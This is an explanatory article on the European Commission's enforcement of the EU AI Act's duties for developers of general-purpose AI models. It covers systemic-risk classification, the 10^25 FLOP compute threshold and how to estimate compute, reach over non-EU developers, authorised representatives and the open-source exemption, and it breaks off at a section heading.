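# Enforcing the EU AI Act against developers of the most advanced AI models

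## What the Act requires and who enforces it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since then. Most of it concerns products and services that use AI, such as software for screening job applicants, but one chapter places duties on the companies that develop the large models on which many of those products run. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce that chapter. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can now demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

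Nearly all the companies that develop the most advanced models are American or Chinese and do most of their work outside the EU. A European regulator therefore has legal power over firms whose laboratories it cannot easily visit and which understand their technology much better than it does. Whether it can use that power depends on a series of practical steps, and a case could fail at any of them.

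### Models, providers and systemic risk

The chapter applies to *general-purpose AI models*, which Article 3(63) defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This definition is taken from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

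"Significant generality" is vague, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, uses a rough numerical test. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Office treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. The models behind the well-known chatbots easily pass this test.

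The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained component, and it becomes a system once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a general-purpose AI model, GPT. According to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions, AI agents, which carry out actions as well as producing text, typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as systems, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to them. The distinction determines which authority supervises what, and with which powers.

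The duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. The duties apply wherever the provider has its headquarters. Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on their own data. They become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which keeps the number of companies the AI Office has to watch fairly small.

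The Act then singles out models that carry *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

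This test is partly relative, since the most advanced models become ordinary within a year. The Act also sets a fixed threshold by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive use in cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

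### Two layers of duties

Article 53 sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider must write up how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and keep this up to date. It hands the file over when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.
- **Information for downstream developers.** Companies that build products on the model must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
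- **A copyright policy.** The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must find and respect the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want others to mine their works for data.
- **A public summary of the training content.** This must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office.

Of these, only the summary has to be public. OpenAI says it is publishing such summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Outsiders can see the rest only if the company chooses to disclose it, and the Commission has to request it.

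The first two duties do not apply to providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, along with information on its architecture and use. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, so providers of those models must follow the documentation rules even if anyone can download the model.

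Providers in the systemic-risk tier have four more duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which would include protecting the trained parameters from theft.

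Incident reporting is narrower than it sounds. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

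A near miss, in which a model does something alarming but harms no one, does not clearly count as a "serious incident" under the Act. The definition also refers to a malfunctioning *system*, while the duty to report falls on the provider of the *model*, which may not be the company running the product.

Article 55 does not quantify any of the duties it imposes, so a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about how much testing reflects the state of the art or how much cybersecurity is adequate. Until European technical standards exist, providers can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, or demonstrate some other adequate means of compliance.

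### The Commission and the national authorities

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and any reference in the Act to the Office legally means the Commission. The institution that makes decisions against developers therefore also conducts the EU's trade policy, including its trade talks with the United States. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and resources, and by August 2029 it must report on whether the EU needs a dedicated agency.

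Member states do most of the enforcement for AI systems. Each has to designate a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), calls the result a hybrid model. The national half started slowly. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for systems that the EU's own institutions use.

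National authorities cannot enforce the model duties themselves. They can only ask the Commission to use its powers, and only where this is necessary for their own work. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, national authorities in principle enforce the rules and must cooperate on cross-border cases, as Marcelin notes. With a single enforcer, a slow or understaffed national authority cannot hold up a case against a large developer. But if the Commission decides not to act against a developer, no national regulator can step in.

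### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force six days before the Commission's powers began. News coverage of it centred on delay, which is accurate for one part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

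The amending regulation does not change Articles 51 to 55, which classify general-purpose models and set the duties on them, or Articles 88 to 94 and 101, which contain the enforcement powers and the fines. It also leaves the starting dates for all of these unchanged. The only article it amends in the chapter on models is the one on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act that gives it general validity across the EU, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

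The change that matters most to the large developers is the new Article 75(1), which makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. If OpenAI sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. If an unrelated software company builds a chatbot on that model, a national authority supervises the chatbot. The rule has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, where national authorities keep their role. The AI Office also takes over supervision of AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under EU law.

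The AI Office has broader powers over these systems than over models. The new Articles 75a to 75d let its officials enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, seal rooms, and impose recurring penalty payments until the company complies. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, include none of these powers. Under those articles, the Commission asks for documents and access to the model, and relies on the threat of a fine if the company refuses.

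So the AI Office has stronger tools for investigating a chatbot than for investigating the model underneath it, which seems strange when the gravest risks are supposed to come from the model. If it inspected premises because of the chatbot, it could apparently use what it found against the model's developer, because the regulation limits the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act, which includes the model duties. A developer would surely contest that use in court. The practical gain might be small anyway, because the power covers only premises in the EU. For an American company, those may be sales and policy offices, far from where it trains its models.

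### When the rules apply

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The dates differ because Article 113 sets different start dates for different parts of the Act. The chapter containing the duties started early, while the chapter containing the enforcement powers started a year later, on the Act's general start date. The article on fines is in another chapter that started early, so the legislators added an exception to delay it.

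For that year, companies had binding duties that the Commission could not enforce. Providers still had to notify it of their most advanced models, and the AI Office held informal exchanges with companies, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" that the AI Office would continue and probably intensify after August 2026, using its formal powers where talking is not enough. Because the dialogues take place in private, the first months of enforcement could look much like the year before to outsiders, and a lack of public cases is weak evidence of whether the Act is being enforced.

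Article 111(3) gives providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so this grace period covers fewer of the models in wide use as time passes. For high-risk systems, the Act ends the equivalent protection once the provider significantly changes the design, but Article 111(3) has no such rule for models. A company could therefore argue that a new release is only an update of a model it launched before the cut-off.

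To take a case from beginning to end, the Commission would have to:

1. decide whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk tier;
2. establish that the Act reaches the developer and the conduct in question;
3. obtain information, through dialogue or by formal request (Article 91);
4. test the model, if the documents do not settle the matter (Article 92);
5. prove that the developer broke a duty;
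6. order changes, or restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93);
7. impose a fine and collect it (Article 101).

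## Deciding which models carry systemic risk

The Article 55 duties apply only to providers of models classified as carrying systemic risk, so a case about a dangerous model has to begin by showing that the model belongs in that category. Articles 51 and 52 of the Act govern the classification.

### Ways into the tier

A model enters the systemic-risk tier mainly by having high-impact capabilities. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page calls for assessing these with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but it does not name any. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) left the choice to future delegated acts, which are secondary laws that let the Commission update certain details of the Act. For now, classification depends almost entirely on the presumption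 that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

Providers apply this test to their own models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Providers reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total. The notification gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider arrived at it. If providers comply, the AI Office should learn about a new model well before the public does.

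This arrangement leaves a gap for a model that reaches the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP. As Article 51 is worded, such a model has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the tier. But the European Commission holds that, until it sets other benchmarks, providers must notify it only if a model meets the compute threshold or is a large enough modification of a model already in the tier. The provider of an unusually efficient model therefore does not have to notify the Commission, which has to find the model itself.

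A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that the model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks. The provider must prove this, and can submit benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model still poses systemic risks when its provider mitigates them. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would probably have a reasonable case in 2026, since the leading models use many times more compute.

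Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The Article 55 duties apply in the meantime, so a provider cannot delay them by submitting weak arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also *designate* a model, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office. For this it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

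- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market;
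- the number of registered end users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU, a threshold that any successful commercial model could pass. Market impact is only one of seven criteria, but it gives the Commission an argument for designating a technically ordinary model that is very widely used.

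Designation also serves as the remedy when a provider should have notified a model and did not. The European Commission distinguishes the two uses, and they have different consequences for the provider:

| Way into the tier | Who acts | When the Article 55 duties begin | Way out under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The provider notifies | When the model meets the condition | Argue with the notification that the model is an exception |
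| The same, but the provider failed to notify | The Commission designates, and may fine the provider | When the model met the condition, so before the designation | None specified |
| Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | The Commission designates, with or without a qualified alert | When the Commission informs the provider | Request reassessment after six months, giving new reasons |

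A provider whose request for reassessment fails can try again after another six months. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A company that notified the Commission of a leading model in 2025 has no equivalent right to ask for that model to be removed from the systemic-risk tier once newer models have overtaken it. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, old models will accumulate in the tier until their providers withdraw them.

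The Commission has been able to make all of these decisions since 2 August 2025.

### What counts towards the total

The threshold applies to cumulative training compute. As a general rule, the European Commission says providers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main pre-training run, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, the fine-tuning that follows, and the computing used to produce any existing model weights that the provider merges or starts from. If the provider uses a model to generate training data that it does not publish, it must count the computing for every sample generated, even if it generates 100 answers and trains on only the best ten.

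Providers may leave out the computing they use for:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible;
- evaluations and adversarial testing;
- research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it;
- training a parent model from which the new model is distilled;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

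The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute as long as the provider honestly believes the result is accurate within 30 per cent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, and still be within the permitted error. Any model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could belong in the systemic-risk tier, but its provider would have no duty to notify the Commission. The provider must document its assumptions, however, so the AI Office could check whether it chose them to stay under the threshold.

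These guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts differently will probably have to defend its method.

### Working out an estimate

For a standard language model, the European Commission gives a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

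A parameter is an adjustable number inside the model, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing the token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

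A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates a similar figure for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

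Training on more data can push a model over the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Two small models in the annex to the Commission's guidelines were each trained on 36 trillion tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on that much data would reach 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

The other method in the guidelines estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. It suits a developer that has good logs of its training run but an unusual model design.

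The simple formula assumes that every token uses every parameter. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many specialised parts, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Its more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass, which implies counting only the parameters each token uses.

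Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute, calculated from the active parameters, is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Using the total number of parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is 20 times too high. A company can therefore build a very large model of this kind without entering the systemic-risk tier.

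Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", lowers the count in a different way. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 400-billion-parameter model above generated one trillion of those tokens, and nobody published them, the provider adds the compute used to generate them, about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher does not count, although much of the student's ability may come from it.

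The rules are less clear when a company distils its own flagship model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. On that view, a smaller distilled version might get the same classification as the flagship, however little compute its own training used. A provider would presumably answer that the smaller model had its own pre-training run and is therefore a new model. But the Commission's view also strengthens companies' case for extending the grace period to new releases built on an old pre-training run.

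Reinforcement learning adds to the total. A model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first example is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold. Each token in an attempt takes about two operations per parameter to generate and another six to train on, so about 6.6 trillion tokens of attempts would use up the difference. An estimate based on the pre-training data alone would miss this compute. Developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning therefore have to keep counting after pre-training ends, because a model that was well below the threshold can still cross it late in training.

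### Companies that modify another developer's model

Fine-tuning a model makes a company a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the modification alone would use as much compute as training a frontier model did in 2023.

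A company that modifies a model often will not know how much compute the original developer used. If it cannot estimate this, it compares the compute used for its modification with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, and with a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission of the model and take on the Article 55 duties. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications would meet the compute threshold and described it as mainly forward-looking. In late August 2026, its website still carried the 2025 guidelines, with no sign of a revised rule.

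The one-third rule can miss dangerous changes because they can take little compute. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, acknowledges that people can more easily circumvent or remove safeguards once a model is open-source. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and redistributes it might use a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that this significantly changes the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only an indicator. But it would have to justify departing from its own published figure, and the other party may be an individual with no office and little money.

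### The count and the missing list

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. It found another 22 that it believes are below the line but cannot confidently rule out. This count dates from mid-2025 and is the latest that Epoch has published for this threshold. It covers the whole world, leaves out fine-tuned variants and includes models that have since been superseded, so it is not the same as the number of models with duties under the Act. A few of the estimates show the range:

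| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | High precision |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |

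Only nine of the 33 entries are labelled high-precision. Epoch gives no figure for several of the best-known models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and instead infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they exceed the threshold.

An official list should make such guesswork unnecessary. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The Act sets no deadline for publication, and as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published the list. Confidentiality could justify leaving out a model that its developer has not yet announced, but it is hard to see how it could justify leaving out models that anyone can buy access to.

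The AI Office must already have its own working list of systemic-risk models. When it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, providers of these models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Without a public list, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider has notified a model, whether the Commission has accepted any arguments for an exception, or whether it has ever designated a model. Companies that modify models also need to know whether the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, because the fallback version of the one-third rule depends on it.

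### The dispute over the threshold

The European Commission favoured compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which a provider can estimate fairly easily. The Commission explained in its questions and answers that the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. Reaching it cost tens of millions of euros, and a handful of companies had models above it.

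The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now much easier to reach. The Commission's annex assumes that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed in practice. At that lower speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in a little over three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon and Anthropic run in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If a single training run could use the whole site at the same efficiency, it would reach the threshold in about eight hours. The largest training run known to Epoch, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold.

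As a result, the tier includes more and more models that are no longer close to the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Each additional model gives the AI Office more notifications, safety documents and possibly arguments for exceptions to read, which leaves less time for the models that matter most.

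Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would help only for a while. Of the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that have a numerical estimate, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would remain. But Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch concluded that regulators who use compute thresholds must either raise them over time or cope with a large number of models.

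Raising the threshold would also worsen the opposite problem, that capable models can fall below it. Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute by withholding the known figure for one model at a time and estimating it from the scores. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, so it performed like a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25. For Llama-3 405B the estimate was too low, at 2.6 × 10^25 instead of 3.8 × 10^25. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which makes the threshold a poor guide to capability for any model close to it.

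Better training methods widen this gap by getting more capability out of each operation, and distillation hides some of the computing a model depends on. Reasoning models complicate this further because they improve their answers by computing for longer during use, and that computing doesn't count as training.

Defenders of the threshold can accept most of this criticism, and the Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. But a company can calculate compute before it trains the model, and the AI Office can check the figure against records of chips and hours. A test based on benchmarks would track capability more closely, but it would give a firm result only after training, and the parties could argue over which benchmarks to use and how hard the developer had tried to score well. The Act uses compute only as a first filter. The exception procedure can release harmless models above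 the threshold, and designation can bring in dangerous models below it.

This defence is sound as long as the Commission uses designation. Designation requires staff to look for capable models below the compute threshold, evidence that will survive a challenge in court, and the political will to put extra duties on a company that has broken no rule. The exception procedure needs much less initiative from the Commission, since companies bring the cases. If the Commission is passive, the filter will therefore mostly fail by missing models that carry systemic risk.

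The Commission has had scientific help with alternatives from an international pool of experts, which its Joint Research Centre (JRC) coordinated between September 2024 and June 2025. The JRC (2025) published six reports from this work, including a study of compute thresholds and a framework for categorising general-purpose models. The reports informed the guidelines, which still relied mainly on compute. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note seen by the news service MLex prioritised a review of the compute threshold for 2026 and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. This order suggests the Commission was more concerned about the length of the list than about the models missing from it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026, and no delegated act appears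 to have changed it since.

The dispute has little practical effect on the flagship models of the largest American developers, because they are almost certainly far above any threshold under discussion. It matters more for efficient, distilled and mixture-of-experts models, including many of the open-weight models from Chinese developers.

### Finding a model that nobody notified

A developer might train a model above the threshold and release it in the EU without saying so. An outsider who suspected this would start with whatever the developer had disclosed. The numbers of parameters and training tokens are enough for the formula above, and the number of chips and the length of training are enough for the hardware method. When developers disclose neither pair of figures, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores or from how much hardware the company has. Epoch runs an automated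 search for newly released models every week and says it generally adds major ones to its database within two weeks.

Such estimates can support a suspicion but will rarely prove a breach. Epoch AI labels its records as accurate within a factor of three, ten or 30. In the most accurate category, an estimate has to exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the true figure is clearly over the threshold, and in the least accurate it has to exceed 3 × 10^26. For a model close to the threshold, only the developer's own records would show whether it was over.

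The outsider would then have to persuade the AI Office to request those records. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before the Office, reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful, since an engineer who worked on the training run could know the true figure or where to find it. The Scientific Panel could also issue a qualified alert. If the Commission confirmed the suspicion, it could designate the model and fine the provider for failing to notify the Commission, and the Article 55 duties would apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

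These methods work only for models that somebody has made public. If a company trains a model and keeps it for internal use, there are no benchmark scores to analyse and no release for an automated search to find. The AI Office learns of such a model only if the company notifies it or an insider reports it.

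## Reaching developers outside the EU

The Commission must classify the model and show that the Act binds the company that made it. Article 2(1)(a) covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is established, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), an earlier marked-up copy of the Act.

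The Act reaches further abroad for AI systems than for models, because Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. If a consultancy in New York runs an analysis through an AI system and emails the result to a client in Paris, the rules for systems can apply to the consultancy, but the email does not place the underlying model on the EU market. Whether a model is on the EU market also does not depend on where the computers are. A Chinese company could train a model in Finland without placing it on the EU market, or place one on the market from servers in Beijing.

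### What counts as placing a model on the market

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the EU by any one of several routes. Examples include providing an API (which lets other companies' software send requests to the model), building the model into a chatbot or mobile app, selling access through a cloud service, copying the model onto a customer's machines, and uploading the weights (the trained parameters) to a public repository. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use several of these routes to serve European customers, so they could hardly dispute that they have placed models on the EU market.

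Whether a downloadable model reaches the EU market is more open to argument. The Commission reads its examples in line with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which an online offer reaches the EU market if the seller targets customers there. Signs of targeting include language, currency and delivery area. It is not enough that people in the EU can open the website. A developer that posted its weights only on a Chinese-language site might therefore argue that it never targeted the EU, though the argument would be weaker if it used an international repository with many European users. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found the guidelines useful on this question but not sufficient, and advised companies to assess each case.

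A model can also enter the EU market inside another company's product. If a developer supplies its model to a software company in the EU, the developer is the provider of the model and the software company may be the provider of the resulting system. If the software company is outside the EU, the Commission considers that the model enters the EU market when the finished product does. The developer normally becomes the model's provider at that point, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

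*Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) describes such a product in development. Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco, built its own model, Tenet, on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If Harvey sells Tenet in the EU, Moonshot has duties there as the provider of K3. Harvey would become a model provider only if it had changed K3 significantly, which is unlikely under the Commission's one-third rule.

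A developer can avoid this responsibility by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use in the EU, as well as integration into systems intended for the EU market. If another company ignores the exclusion and sells a product containing the model in the EU, it becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document a training run it did not carry out and, for a model in the systemic-risk tier, assess and reduce the model's risks, which few software companies could do.

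Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, only partly excluded the EU. Meta withheld the rights to the image-processing models from people living in the EU and companies based there. But it let end users in the EU use products that incorporated those models, so an American company could build such a product and sell it there. Under the Commission's later guidelines, Meta would probably still count as the provider.

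When a developer properly excludes the EU, these rules give the Commission someone easier to pursue, because responsibility passes to whoever sells the product there. When a foreign developer does not exclude the EU and ignores the Act, it remains the provider, and the European companies using its model do not take over its duties. The Act places duties on importers and distributors, but it defines both only in terms of AI systems, so a model has no legal importer for the Commission to pursue instead.

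The Act can apply to a model even if its developer only uses it in-house. The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to screen every request from European users of its chatbot. The developer could object that the Act defines making available as *supply*, and that a company using its own model does not supply it to anyone. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, which matters for the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

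### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a model on the market. Friedl (2025) notes that the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices contain similar requirements. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the article, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. The mandate must empower the representative to:

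- verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Articles 53 and 55;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, along with the provider's contact details;
- give the AI Office the information needed to demonstrate compliance, on a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model, including when it forms part of another product.

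The AI Office can write to the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. The representative is in the EU, holds the model's technical documentation and must answer the Office's questions about it, so the Office does not have to rely on a foreign government to deliver its letters.

The representative must also end the mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. But a subsidiary is unlikely to resign from representing its parent company, and an outside firm would lose a paying client by resigning. An outside firm would also struggle to check whether the provider was meeting some of its duties. It could confirm that a safety report exists, but it would need considerable expertise to judge whether the testing behind it reflected the state of the art.

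Article 101 provides for fines on providers, so the representative is not fined in the provider's place. A Chinese developer could therefore appoint a small compliance firm in the EU as its representative without putting any of its own assets there.

Failing to appoint a representative is a breach in itself. The Commission can ask the provider to appoint one and can fine it. The breach should be easy to prove, because it depends only on whether the company has a signed mandate. But the Act does not automatically bar the model from the market, and the Commission would be pursuing a company with no contact in the EU. Data protection law offers a precedent. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses, €525,000 for having no EU representative.

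The AI Office has started to check whether providers have appointed a representative. Mätzler reads its August 2026 requests for information as a sign that it expects them to have done so by now. His firm sells representation services, so it benefits if providers take the duty seriously, but it has also dealt with the Office on their behalf.

### What an open-source licence excuses

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to appoint a representative or meet the two documentation duties. It must still publish a summary of the training content. Anyone can look for that summary, so checking for it is a simple first test of whether a foreign open-weight developer is following the Act.

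To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it; publishing the weights is not enough. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences fail because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions.

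The developer also cannot make money from access to the model, for example by offering it only on its own website with advertising. Requiring users to hand over personal data generally counts as payment. Selling optional services does not affect the exemption, so a company can give away the weights and also sell access through an API.

Like the other exemptions, the exemption from appointing a representative ends if the model is in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission may want to designate a model just below the compute threshold because of its capabilities, but until it does so, the developer may have no duty to keep documentation or to have any contact in the EU. The AI Office would then have to build its case from public information and whatever the developer agreed to send.

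### Three kinds of developer compared

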